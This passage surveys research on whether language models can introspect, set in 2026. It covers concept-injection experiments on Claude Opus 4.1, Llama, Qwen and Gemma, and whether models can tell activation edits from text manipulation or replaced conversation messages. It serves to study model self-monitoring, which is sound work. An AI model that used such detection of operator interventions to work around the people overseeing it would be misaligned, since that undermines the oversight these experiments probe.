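*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a model may report injections only because it has noticed something odd. In Lindsey's trials, activations were unusual exactly when someone had altered them, so the answers can't show whether the model was detecting the alteration or just the unusual activations.

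Singh and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish a concept injected into their activations from one introduced by text. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, so that the text alone made the model's state unusual. When the models could report only an injection or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected many injections with few false alarms, but they also labelled many of the obsession prompts as injections. The researchers then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama's answers were close to chance and leaned towards injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to separate the two interventions. These models could not tell whether a change was in the text or in their activations, even though the obsession prompt was visible to them.

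Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models detect an anomaly more readily than they identify it, and often make up its content. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did about as well when they falsely told it that they had changed its weights rather than its activations. It apparently couldn't tell the two kinds of intervention apart.

Beyond detecting that something is odd, some models appear able to distinguish an injected concept from the text they are reading. Lindsey injected a word's concept into Opus 4.1's activations while it read an unrelated sentence. The model could name the injected word when asked what word it was thinking about, and could copy the sentence exactly when asked to repeat it. But each question specified which of the two to report, so the model didn't have to work out where the word came from. Singh and colleagues could not run their own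 test on Claude because researchers outside Anthropic have no access to its activations.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's activations also contained information about which concept had been injected, not just a general sign that something was odd. When the model was given a list of nine concepts, its late layers identified "programming" nearly every time it was injected and "death" in 89% of cases, but never "cats" or "bread".

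Part of the dispute is about the word "introspection". Singh and colleagues reserve its strong sense for systems that represent their own states as such. They point out that a simple rule could report an injection whenever the activations grew too large, without any self-monitoring. Zou and colleagues use a looser standard and count the detection of an internal change as introspection if the report depends on that change in the right way. The simple rule would be enough for a system to detect that operators had intervened. Mistaking changed text for changed activations is a more serious problem, because the system would then be wrong about where they had intervened.

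A general sense of oddity can still support localisation if a model applies it to each position separately and picks the oddest one. This would explain why Hahami and colleagues and Zou and colleagues found successful localisation when they altered one position among ten. But the method fails when an untouched part looks odder than the altered one, as often happened in the simulations of Rahman and colleagues. In a conversation, operators might replace an early answer with an equally natural one, making the model's genuine later reply seem out of place. To identify the replaced message, the model would have to determine which of the two it would have written. Lindsey's prefill experiment comes closest to showing such a check, but it involved a single word, and the question already specified which one.
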